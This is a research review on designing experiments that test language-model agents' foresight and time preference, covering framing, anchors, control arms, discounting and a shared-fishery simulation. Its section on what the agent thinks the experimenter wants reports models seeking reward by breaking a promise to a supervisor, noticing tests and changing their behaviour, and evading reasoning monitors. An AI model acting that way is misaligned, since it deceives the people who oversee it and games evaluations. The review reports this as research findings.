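Language models can be more sensitive to wording than people are. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) gave models a choice between two options in four emergencies, such as a disease outbreak threatening 600 people. The safe option saved a third of what was at risk, and the gamble saved either everything or nothing. Some prompts described the outcomes as gains ("200 people are saved") and others as losses ("400 people will die"). Before choosing, a model could read a limited number of cards with facts about both options.

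The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between how often each model chose the safe option under gain wording and under loss wording.

| Model | No cards | Up to two cards | Up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |

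Reading about the options usually reduced the effect of the wording but rarely removed it. The reduction is hard to interpret because most of the cards counted against the gamble and may have pushed models toward the safe option whatever the wording. So an experimenter can't assume that giving an agent the facts removes the effect of wording. "B gives you 12 more at step five" and "A loses you 12 at step five" describe the same difference, but an agent may respond to them differently.

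These models answered without reasoning first. Chandramouli and Gernand cite work by Ge and colleagues in which gain and loss wording had largely no effect on reasoning models. But Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found that a reasoning model can show the effect if the prompt names the experiment. When the prompt presented the choice as a routine task, the rate at which gpt-oss-120B chose the safe option differed by only 2 points between wordings. When the prompt said the model was in a framing study, the difference was 62 points, and 79 points in a scenario Bose had invented.

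The same model behaved similarly in a conformity experiment, in which scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer to an easy question about the length of lines. It followed them 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment, and never when the prompt didn't. Two Llama models almost never followed them in either case. A foresight test should therefore avoid words such as "patience", "myopia" and "foresight" in its prompts. It should also keep any description of the agent's character the same in every arm. In Bose's named framing study, one sentence describing the model as skeptical and independent-minded reversed the effect, from 62 points to −32.

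Numbers in the prompt can also act as anchors, pulling estimates toward them. Bose measured this on a scale where 0 means the anchor has no effect and 1 means the estimate moves as much as the anchor does. On general-knowledge questions, gpt-oss-120B scored 0. On questions about invented quantities, it scored between 0.90 and 1.01, compared with about 0.49 for people. Bose points out that relying on the anchor may be rational when the prompt gives no other information.

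Numbers in the added text can anchor an agent's forecasts in an invented environment, where the agent has no knowledge of its own to check them against. If the text mentions that an account can hold 500 units, the agent may expect large later payments. Haaland and colleagues, in their guide to information experiments, recommend testing the effect of irrelevant numbers and asking about some beliefs in words or on a different scale. For example, the experimenter could tell some copies of the agent that this is decision number 12 and see whether they forecast a payment of 12. The experimenter could ask other copies which option pays more after step 0, without asking for an amount.

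The order of the options can also have a large effect. In the study by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, Qwen3-4B chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline between one and five years away, only the six-month option could pay in time, but the model still chose the ten-year option 47% to 53% of the time. It was mostly choosing by position, and the size of the later sum made almost no difference. Without a deadline, its preference was stable when the options were swapped. At least 95% of the time, the strongest models in the comparison, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the option that could meet the deadline.

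If B is always listed second, an agent that prefers whichever option comes second could look patient. Each arm should use both orders equally often, and the experimenter should check the effect of order separately in each arm, since added text can change that effect.

### What the agent thinks the experimenter wants

Added text can also carry an implied instruction if the agent infers from it what someone wants it to choose. Training gives models a reason to look for such clues, because an automated grader scores many of their outputs. A model is called reward-seeking if it does what it believes the grader rewards, even when its users or developers want something else.

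Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The copies then did a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool but could finish only by using it.

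A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty evidently depended heavily on what it thought would score well. These results come from unfinished versions in a single training run, so the rates may not apply to current public models.

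A similar agent in a foresight test might choose B because it thinks patience will score well. This is more likely in the supplied arm than in the baseline arm, because the list of later payments is a clue to the test's purpose.

An agent can infer a person's wishes from text that doesn't mention that person. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues taught models about the preferences of only one party. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership favoured it too, and adopted it. Similarly, an agent that reads a careful account of B's later payment may infer that its user values later payments.

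Moral language can influence an agent even when it adds no new facts. Both sets of documents about honesty made the early version break its promise much less often than it had before the extra training, even though one set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made honesty more prominent in the model's decisions. An experimenter should therefore describe payments and dates, and avoid calling A "short-sighted" or B "responsible".

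Agents can also recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour in response. Højmark and colleagues chose not to state the grader's preferences in the prompt, partly because a capable model might realise that it was being tested. In one transcript they selected, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between users and graders as a test and wrote its code in the users' preferred style. An agent that suspects a test may therefore do the opposite of what the text seems to recommend.

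Reading the agent's reasoning will catch only some of these cases. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about their grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one.

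Participants may respond to what the experimenter seems to want, which economists call a demand effect. Haaland and colleagues recommend using short, neutral wording and asking participants what they think the study is about. With a language model, the experimenter can ask that question in a separate copy of the conversation.

They also describe demand treatments, which tell participants outright what the experimenter expects. In the A/B example, some copies in the supplied arm would include the sentence "We expect agents shown this list to choose A", and others would include the same sentence with B. Suppose the agent chooses B in 20% of baseline decisions, 50% of supplied decisions when told that A is expected, and 63% when told that B is expected. A hint of that strength can't account for the whole shift, because the agent chooses B far more often than in the baseline arm even when the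 hint favours A. Studies of people have found fairly moderate responses to demand treatments. However, a model that treats stated expectations as a trap could choose B more often when told that A is expected, so the experimenter should also read some of the agent's reasoning.

### Control arms for the A/B example

Control arms can show which part of the added text changed the agent's choices. Each one presents the same decision as the baseline arm, followed by one of these texts.

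| Arm | Added text | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied | Option A: 10 at step 0, nothing at steps 1 to 5. Option B: 4 at step 0, nothing at steps 1 to 4, 12 at step 5. | The agent didn't know about the 12 |
| Placebo | Payments from option A and option B go to the same account. The account records each payment at the step when it arrives, from step 0 to step 5. | Extra text or a mention of later steps is enough |
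| Near-term only | Option A: 10 at step 0, nothing at steps 1 to 3. Option B: 4 at step 0, nothing at steps 1 to 3. This list ends at step 3. | Any list of payments is enough |
| Instruction | Consider the long-term results of each option before you choose. | A push toward the long term is enough |
| Reversed | Option A: 10 at step 0, nothing at steps 1 to 4, 12 at step 5. Option B: 4 at step 0, nothing at steps 1 to 5. | The agent picks B whenever later payments come up |
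| Reworded | Step 0: A pays 10 and B pays 4. Steps 1 to 4: neither pays. Step 5: A pays nothing and B pays 12. | One particular wording caused the shift |

The placebo text deliberately mentions later steps, because a text that described only the colour of the account page would control for length but not for attention to the future. The placebo must also treat both options equally and contain no amounts that could act as anchors.

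Suppose the agent chooses B in 20% of decisions in the baseline arm, 27% in the placebo arm and 58% in the supplied arm. The best estimate of the information's effect is then 58 − 27 = 31 percentage points, not the 38-point difference between the supplied and baseline arms. This assumes that wording has the same effect in the placebo and supplied arms, which may be false if the supplied text sounds more like a recommendation.

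The near-term arm has the same format as the supplied arm, including the zeros, but ends at the limit of what an agent with h = 3 considers. Such an agent learns nothing from it and should stay with A. The arm's last sentence is there because an agent might otherwise assume the list is complete and conclude that B never yields the 12.

In the reversed arm, the short-term option also pays more later. The experimenter has to change the environment so that A really pays 12 at step five. Otherwise, the arm tests whether the agent believes false statements about consequences. A is now better at every step where the options differ, so an agent that chooses B has probably misread the list or taken the mention of later payments as a hint. This arm can't show much if the agent already chooses A every time in the baseline arm, because it can't choose A more often.

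Haaland and colleagues also recommend an active control group, which receives different information on the same subject instead of none. Side effects such as extra attention should then be similar in both groups. For the A/B example, the experimenter could create a second environment in which B pays 5 at step five instead of 12. B would then total 9 instead of 16, while A would still total 10, so a patient agent should choose B in the first environment and A in the second. This is the cleanest comparison available, because the two lists differ only in that one number and each is true of its own environment. An agent that treats any mention of a later payment as a recommendation would choose B in both.

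Researchers who study people can also wait a few weeks before measuring choices, when the effect of drawing attention to a subject should have faded. Waiting doesn't help with a language-model agent if the text is still in its prompt, so the control arms matter more.

A foresight test should use several wordings of the supplied consequences and report the result for each, because one neutral rewording isn't enough to show that wording doesn't matter. In Chandramouli and Gernand's study, the effect of gain and loss wording without cards varied by 7 to 50 points among three versions of the same scenarios, depending on the model. If an agent's choices shift with only one wording, the facts alone can't explain the shift.

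### What a bare instruction can show

In the instruction arm, experimenters tell the agent to think about the long term but give it no facts. If the agent switches to B, the instruction may have reminded it to look further ahead, and it found the 12 itself. Or it may have adopted a new aim and chosen the option that seemed more patient. Asking separate copies for their forecasts helps distinguish these explanations, because only an agent that looked further ahead should newly forecast the 12.

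If the instruction has no effect but the facts do, the agent was probably willing to consider the future but unable to work it out. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, a study of language models choosing laboratory experiments. They gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, seven search problems, such as finding the best protein variant or the best reaction conditions. The models proposed experiments in batches and saw the results, which came from existing data, before choosing the next batch.

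A good search has to include some experiments whose results are hard to predict, because those experiments reveal the most. Exploration came up in 92% of the models' reasoning traces, but the models mostly chose experiments close to ones they had already seen. When Akke and colleagues explicitly told the models to explore, none of the measures of exploration changed, which suggests that a preference for safe choices was not the cause.

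They then gave the models a tool that estimated the result of each possible experiment and how uncertain that estimate was. This moved the models' choices about halfway toward those of statistical methods that favor experiments with uncertain results. When the researchers also removed the list of past results from the prompt, the models explored about as much as one of those methods. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models had a "competence gap": they were inclined to explore but couldn't identify which experiments would be informative.

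The tool could also filter the candidates using a search strategy that the model selected, so some of the improvement may have come from following the tool's recommendations rather than from the information it provided. More exploration also didn't reliably improve results. Still, the instruction arm made unwillingness to explore a much less likely explanation.

### Telling similar agents apart

The arms are most useful together, because agents can make the same choice in one arm for different reasons. All the agents in this table choose A in the baseline arm.

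| Agent | Placebo | Near-term only | Instruction | Supplied | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, can't compute past step three | A | A | A | B | A |
| Patient, looks past step three only if prompted | A | A | B | B | A |
| Foresees the 12, discounts at γ = 0.8 | A | A | A | A | A |
| The same, but obeys direct instructions | A | A | B | A | A |
| The same, but takes any mention of later steps as a hint to choose B | B | B | B | B | B |
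| Picks the option listed with the largest number | A | A | A | B | A |

Without the control arms, the experimenter would see four of these agents switch to B in the supplied arm and might give all four the same diagnosis. But the first agent needs better planning or supplied facts, the second needs only a reminder, and the fifth had already foreseen the 12 and was responding to the hint.

The last agent makes the same choices as the first in every arm, although it doesn't weigh the payments at all. The two would choose differently if A paid 10 now and 4 at step five, while B paid 1 now and 11 at step five. A patient agent that reads both lists would choose A, for a total of 14 against 12, but an agent that looks for the largest number would choose B. A foresight test should therefore include some decisions in which the option with the largest later payment has the lower total.

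## When the agent knows the consequences and still chooses the short-term option

Suppose an agent correctly restates that option B yields 12 at step five and expects to receive it, but still picks option A. If the control arms also show no sign that the wording affected its choice, the likely remaining explanations are a short-horizon preference and a failure to use the information.

The right choice depends on the agent's goal. A is better for an agent that discounts future rewards at γ = 0.8, but a mistake for one trying to finish with the highest total.

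*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tries to estimate both causes from an agent's choices. Its model of the agent has a discount factor, which sets how much later results count, and a separate probability that the agent judges a given decision by its immediate result alone. A discount factor of zero and a probability of one predict the same choices, because in both cases the agent judges every decision by its immediate result. The two causes predict different choices if the agent ignores later results only some of the time.

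This table shows how often three agents would choose B as its late payoff grows. All three know about the payoff.

| B's payoff at step five | Discounts at γ = 0.8 | Ignores later payoffs in 40% of decisions | Always ignores later payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| 20 | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| 200 | 100% | 60% | 0% |

The discounting agent switches once the payoff passes about 18.3. The second agent adds up the payments correctly whenever it considers them, so a larger payoff makes no difference to it. The last column could describe an agent that gives later payoffs no weight or one that never uses what it knows about them. Changing the payoffs can't distinguish these two agents, so the experimenter has to change the aim.

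### Right calculations and wrong actions

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest report of models failing to use what they know about consequences. The language models were given bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly presses one of several buttons, each with an unknown average reward. Pressing an unfamiliar button may give up some reward now, but what the agent learns can raise its later rewards.

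A standard method for this problem, called UCB, scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons the agent has tried less often. The researchers told Gemma2 27B, a mid-sized Google model from 2024, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. Over 64 games of 50 steps each, its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of them, it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried, which the researchers call a greedy choice.

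The prompt told the model to maximise its total reward, so a preference for early rewards is an unlikely explanation. A greedy choice can differ from the right one only while some buttons remain untried, so most of the errors were failures to try something new. When Schmied and colleagues made the agent try every button at the start, Gemma2 27B nearly matched UCB. The A/B decision is more like that case, because the agent reads the payoffs of both options before it chooses. The gap between knowing the better option and choosing it could therefore be much smaller there.

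Following UCB's recommendation also doesn't always earn the most reward in a short game. With 20 buttons, the two larger Gemma2 models had lost less reward than UCB by step 50. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the game being short, and greedy play may have lost the models little reward, although it went against their instructions.

The same study shows that an agent can repeat a choice just because it appears often in the agent's history. When the prompt contained a long history of one button, the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, pressed the most frequent button 96% of the time, even if its rewards were low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time. An agent that has already picked A many times in one conversation might keep picking it for this reason, so each decision should go to a fresh copy of the agent.

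### Deep searches that barely affect the move

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* studies models that write out future consequences themselves. The models played four-in-a-row on a board with 4 rows and 9 columns. For the 14 models that showed their full reasoning, GPT-5 turned 9,696 pieces of reasoning into search trees, which record the moves a model considered and the moves it expected to follow. The deepest line in each tree averaged 1.78 moves, counting each player's moves separately. Earlier research estimated that people look four to six moves ahead in this game.

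The researchers then tried to predict each model's moves from its trees. One formula scored only the position right after each candidate move. Another scored the positions at the ends of the lines and worked backwards, assuming each player would choose the best continuation. The first formula predicted moves better for all 13 models with enough data. The first formula alone was right on 1,236 turns, and the second alone was right on 512.

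A third formula put a weight between 0 and 1 on the deeper positions, and the best-fitting weight was close to zero for every model. With a different method of scoring positions, the weight stayed close to zero for most models but rose to 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and to 0.44 for one setting of GPT-OSS-120B.

The researchers call this weight a discount factor, but a low value doesn't indicate impatience here, because a win counts the same whenever it comes. A model playing to win has no reason to give the next position more weight than a later one. However, the researchers suggest that a model's predictions could become so unreliable at greater depth that using them would make its moves worse, which would be a good reason to ignore its deeper lines. An experimenter could remove that reason by giving the model accurate consequences, but nobody told these models the true result of a line.

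To test whether the written reasoning affects the move, the researchers deleted parts of it for three models and had each choose again without further reasoning.

| Reasoning the researchers removed | Moves that changed |
|---|---|
| The final decision | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| The final decision and all analysis of the largest rejected option | 0.0% to 1.2% |
| The final decision and all analysis of the chosen move | 32.0% to 60.2% |
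| The same, after restoring paragraphs that mention only the model's own next move | 2.5% to 4.5% |
| The same, after also restoring paragraphs about the opponent's reply | 2.1% to 3.7% |

The analysis of the chosen move clearly matters. The researchers' other conclusion, that the deeper analysis has almost no effect, is less secure. They base it on the finding that restoring the shallow paragraphs was nearly enough to bring back the original move. But a paragraph that mentions only the next move may state the result of a deeper search, such as that the move looks strong, so deleting the search would leave its conclusion in place. Restoring any paragraph that names the move may also be enough to make the agent consider it again.

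### Reading values inside the model

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, looked for the missing knowledge in the models' internal activity. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B in two environments. In Grid, the agent tries to cross a small map it has only partly seen in as few steps as possible. In WebShop, it searches a simulated online shop for a product that fits a customer's instructions.

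The researchers first determined the better action at each decision. In Grid, it was the move that left the shortest path to the goal on the map so far. In WebShop, they had the model continue 40 times from each candidate product and compared the average final rewards. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts the better action from the model's internal activity before the model starts to answer, and tested it on new decisions.

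| Environment | Model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the model's choice right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% |
| Grid | GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| Grid | Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| WebShop | GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% |

In Grid, the probe found the better move in nearly every case where the model chose a worse one. It did so even when an obstacle forced a detour, so it wasn't just picking the move that pointed toward the goal. The WebShop figures are harder to interpret because they cover only decisions where the model was already undecided, picking different products across repeated samples. An average of 40 rewards between 0 and 1 can also have a standard error of up to 0.08, which is enough to make the worse of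 two similar products look better.

A more basic problem is that information a probe can read may not be available to the model. The researchers trained the probe on the right answers, so it may pick up a pattern that the model never uses. Luo and colleagues tested this by changing the model's internal activity along the direction the probe reads. The effects on the model's choices were small and inconsistent, which suggests that the model doesn't base its choices on that direction.

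A second method worked better. It learns how the activity changes when the value of an action changes, for example when a free cell on the map becomes blocked. Adding this change in favour of the action that the probe scored highest raised the success rate in Grid from 14% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 59% to 68% for Qwen2.5-32B. GPT-OSS-20B improved from 58% to 64%, which could be due to chance, since there were 100 maps. Average WebShop rewards rose by 0.03 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

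These gains show that pushing a model toward a better action can improve its results. But the direction of every push came from the probe, which was trained on the right answers, so the gains don't show that the model had its own estimate of the action's value and failed to act on it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a similar mismatch for time preference in Qwen3-4B, where a probe read the preference best at layer 26 but changes to the activity shifted it most at layers 19 to 22.

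An experimenter who finds the 12 in an agent's internal activity therefore can't conclude that the agent could use it. The two Qwen models in Luo and colleagues' study also had no reasoning mode, and GPT-OSS-20B ran at its lowest reasoning setting. A model that reasons at length before it acts may make better use of what it represents.

### Do language models have a stable time preference?

A short-horizon preference would be a more convincing explanation if models showed the same preference wherever researchers measured it. So far, results differ even on whether models are patient. In *LLM economicus* (2024), every model discounted delayed money more steeply than people do. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), models chose between $1,000 now and a different sum some months later, and GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve. That paper's main analysis left out models whose choices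 formed no consistent curve. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested, including several that reason before answering, showed no orderly relation between their willingness to wait and the reward for waiting.

In Rios-Sialer and colleagues' questionnaire, by contrast, models were far more patient than people. The questionnaire measures a discount rate k, where a payment after D days is worth its face value divided by 1 + kD. Claude and Gemini both had a rate of 0.0016, which makes $100 in 30 days worth about $95 today. At the human rate of 0.013, the same payment is worth about $72.

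But the same small model looked very impatient when asked in a different way. On the standard questionnaire, Qwen3-4B had a discount rate of 0.0025. When the researchers instead raised the later sum until the model agreed to wait, its average rate was 0.076, about 30 times as high. With step-by-step reasoning, it switched to the later sum on only 10 of the 27 questions, even though that sum rose to 20 times the immediate one. In one case it chose $31 today over $620 in a week.

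Instructions can also change a model's apparent preference. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models eight choices between money sooner and money later, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Each model had to name the first choice in which it would take the later payment. The answers translate into discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95.

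The researchers told the models to be future-oriented in some trials and present-oriented in others. A model that followed both instructions fully would show a difference of 0.33 between the two, and only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close. These two models also favoured earlier payments when the prompt described a national disaster and later payments when it gave them the role of finance minister. GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented.

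Most of the other models either gave the same answer every time or scattered their answers widely. These results may be weak evidence of their preferences. The prompt required them to return only a single number, so a model without a separate reasoning step had to compare eight pairs of payments and find its switching point in one go. Mazyaki and colleagues didn't report a comprehension check, and some models may have been unable to do the task.

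Some stronger models also choose an option by its position, as Qwen3-4B did when Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave it a deadline. This is how often four stronger models chose the larger sum in ten years over $20,000 in six months when the prompt gave no deadline.

| Model | Six-month option listed first | Ten-year option listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
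| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |

Haiku and Sonnet look moderately patient on average, but they mostly picked whichever option was listed second. Opus and GPT-5.4 did tend to prefer the later sum. GPT-5.4 also chose it more often when it was larger, taking $100,000 in ten years 62.5% of the time and $300,000 every time.

When the prompt included a deadline, Claude models almost never chose the ten-year option if the deadline was under ten years and nearly always chose it at exactly ten. Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret this jump as a simple cut-off rule rather than reasoning about which option could deliver in time, but either would produce it. The smaller Claude models went back to choosing by position when the deadline was 20 or 50 years away, which is better evidence for a cut-off rule.

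All of these questions concern money that the model will never receive. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made the choice more real by having 20 models carry out the tasks they picked. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences, so a current model's choices are more plausibly explained by a genuine preference than an older model's are.

Their results also suggest a confound. Given a short and a long version of the same task, models picked the short one more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. If B requires five more steps of dull work before the reward, an agent may choose A to avoid the work rather than the delay. Both options should therefore involve the same amount and kind of work.

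Even a consistent answer to a questionnaire may not predict what an agent does elsewhere. Abels and colleagues compared models' answers to 15 standard tests of preferences with their choices in three games where personal and group interests conflict. The test answers didn't consistently predict behaviour in the games, whereas a model of an agent's behaviour fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others. The preferences tested concerned fairness, other players' payoffs and the environment rather than time. Still, an experimenter who wants to know how an agent weighs delayed benefits in coding work would do better to test it on other coding decisions than to ask it about money.

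### Changing the aim

The most direct follow-up is to repeat the supplied arm with a stated objective, such as "Your only goal is the highest total payment by the end of step five." An agent that prefers short-term payoffs can usually follow this instruction, while an agent that fails to use the information about consequences is more likely to keep choosing A.

For an agent that passed its comprehension checks, the earlier calculation gave probabilities of 0.56 for preference, 0.33 for failure to use the information and 0.10 for limited foresight. Suppose the objective makes an agent with a short-horizon preference switch to B 80% of the time, and the other two kinds of agent 30% of the time.

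| Cause | Before stating the objective | If the agent switches to B | If it stays with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon preference | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Failure to use | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Limited foresight | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

A single case of an agent switching to the long-term option when given an explicit objective distinguishes a short-term preference from a failure to use the information about consequences much better than another null result without an objective. But the agent may not have had a lasting preference for early payments. It may have assumed that the task called for a quick result, as a coding agent might if the user only asks it to make the tests pass. In that case, a clearer instruction would fix the problem.

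In a second test, the experimenter tells a fresh copy of the agent about Sam, who wants the highest total by step five and needs no money before then, and asks which option Sam should take. Because the goal is Sam's, the agent's own time preference is less likely to affect the answer.

| Own choice, no aim stated | Own choice with the objective | Advice to Sam | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
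| A | B | B | A preference for early payments, or an assumption that the task called for them |
| A | A | B | The agent can use the information but doesn't when it acts |
| A | A | A | The agent can't use the information, or misread it in a way the checks missed |

The middle row shows the pattern Schmied and colleagues describe, in which the model identifies the right action but takes a different one. A preference strong enough to override the instruction would also produce this pattern.

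The experimenter should also ask about someone who will leave after step 0 and can't collect anything later, for whom the right advice is A. A model that recommends B to both Sam and this person is probably repeating the common advice to be patient, so its advice to Sam is weak evidence of whether it can use the payoffs.

### Checking for a consistent discount

If the agent chose A because of a preference, its other choices should fit that preference. The experimenter can vary the delay and, at each delay, raise B's late payoff until the agent switches to B. If the preference is stable, the payoff at which the agent switches depends on how it weighs time.

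| Delay before B's late payoff | Discounts at γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic, divides by 1 + 0.3t | Full weight for three steps, none after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 7.5 | 7.8 | 6 |
| 3 steps | 11.7 | 11.4 | 6 |
| 5 steps | 18.3 | 15.0 | Never switches |
| 10 steps | 55.9 | 24.0 | Never switches |

Delays of up to three steps hardly distinguish the first two agents, so the test also needs longer delays. A hyperbolic discount curve is better evidence of a preference for earlier rewards in the arm where the agent is told the consequences than in the baseline arm. In the baseline arm, Gabaix and Laibson's patient agent with noisy forecasts would also produce a hyperbolic curve.

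An agent that randomly fails to use the information has no such switching point. It picks B at about the same rate whether the late payoff is 20 or 200, like the agent in the first table that ignores later payoffs in 40% of decisions. Real results may be less clear, because an agent that would overlook a small payoff might notice a very large one. The experimenter should also be suspicious if raising the late payoff ever makes the agent choose B less often.

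Another check, used in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), is to postpone both options by the same amount. *The additive property of the inconsistency degree in intertemporal decision making* (2010) explains that under exponential discounting, which a fixed γ produces, the preference between two rewards stays the same when both move by the same interval. An agent with γ = 0.8 that prefers A now should still prefer A if every payment arrives 20 steps later.

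The hyperbolic agent should switch from A to B when both options are delayed by 20 steps. With no delay, it scores A at 10 and B at 4 + 12/2.5 = 8.8, so it picks A. With the delay, it scores A at 10/7 = 1.4 and B at 4/7 + 12/8.5 = 2.0, so it picks B. The switch follows from its preference and isn't a sign that it failed to use the information.

A constant risk of losing a payment has the same effect as a fixed γ (*Microfoundations of Discounting*, 2019), so the prompt in all of these tests should state that every payment is certain.

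### Asking for reasons

An agent's stated reasons can suggest which cause to test next, but they can be badly wrong as explanations of its choice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found clear examples in Qwen3-4B after telling it to answer as a person with a heroin addiction. Offered $14 today or $280 in 19 days, it wrote that it preferred the $14, gave a reason and then answered "later". In another question, it argued for taking $47 today in almost the same words whether the later sum was $924 or $925, but it answered "now" at $924 and "later" at $925.

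Models can also give a reason that doesn't fit the case. Without the persona, Qwen3-4B chose $31 today over $85 in a week and mentioned possible inflation, which would have to be extreme to matter over seven days. These examples come from a small model, and stronger models may explain themselves better. But the much larger models in the four-in-a-row results also wrote out considerations that seemed to have little effect on their moves.

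An experimenter can treat each reason the agent gives as a prediction and test it. If the agent says it chose A because the 12 comes too late, the experimenter can move the 12 to step one. If the agent still picks A, it had some other reason. If the agent mentions inflation, the prompt can state that prices won't change.

The reasoning an agent writes before choosing is more useful than an explanation it gives afterwards, because only the earlier text could have affected the choice. With an open model, the experimenter can also edit that reasoning, as in the four-in-a-row study. Suppose the agent notes that B pays 12 at step five and then picks A. The experimenter deletes the note and any later remark that depends on it, then has the agent choose again. If the agent had picked B instead, the same deletion should move it to A if the note mattered. If it picks B just as often without the note,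 the experimenter can't count the note as evidence that the agent weighed the later payment, though the agent may still have read the 12 directly from the prompt.

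## A worked case: agents sharing a fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, April 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a natural resource. Most groups quickly used it up. Groups lasted much longer when the agents were given a one-sentence hint about the effect of taking too much, and the researchers concluded that the agents had failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of their actions. This is a claim about limited foresight, and the hint resembles telling agents the future consequences of their options.

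### The lake

Five agents, all running on the same model, fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch and earns $1,000 per ton. The agents then learn what everyone caught and can talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses. A run lasts at most 12 months.

The group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake forever, because the 50 tons left behind double to 100. That is 10 tons per agent per month, or 120 over the year. If the group takes 70, the remaining 30 tons double to only 60. To refill the lake in one more month, the group then has to cut its catch to 10 tons. Taking 20 extra tons in the first month therefore reduces the second month's catch by 40.

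A single agent can gain from overfishing even when the group loses. Suppose one agent takes all of the extra 20 tons, and all five agents then share the 40-ton cut equally, at 8 tons each. The agent that overfished is still 12 tons better off. A selfish agent with perfect foresight could therefore overfish if it expected the others to help repair the damage, so a collapse alone isn't evidence of limited foresight.

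A preference for early income is a less likely explanation, because the prompt gives each agent the goal of earning as much as possible "in the long run over many months".

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the fishery and on two other scenarios with the same arithmetic, one in which shepherds share a pasture and one in which factory owners pollute a river. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for the full 12 months in 53% of its runs. Several others, including Llama-3-70B and Claude-3 Haiku, used it all up in the first month of every run.

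### What the hint changed

The hint comes from a moral test called universalization, which asks what would happen if everybody did the same. In the fishery, the hint is "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink next month". F is apparently each agent's sustainable share. The paper defines it as the largest total catch that the lake can sustain, which is 50 tons when the lake is full, but the pollution version of the hint gives each factory owner a limit of 10, and the fishery sentence also makes more sense with 10.

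Averaged over the models and the three versions, the hint added about 4 months of survival, 29 units of gain per agent and 24 percentage points of efficiency. The last two figures are the same result, because efficiency is the gain divided by its maximum of 120, and 29/120 is 24%.

The average hides large differences between versions of the game. This table shows how many months the resource lasted without and with the hint.

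| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 → 12.0 | 6.6 → 12.0 | 9.2 → 12.0 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 → 12.0 | 3.2 → 12.0 | 3.6 → 12.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 12.0 |
| Claude-3 Haiku | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 10.4 | 1.0 → 2.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1.0 → 12.0 | 1.0 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |

The arithmetic is the same in every column, so something about the setting or the wording of the hint must have mattered too.

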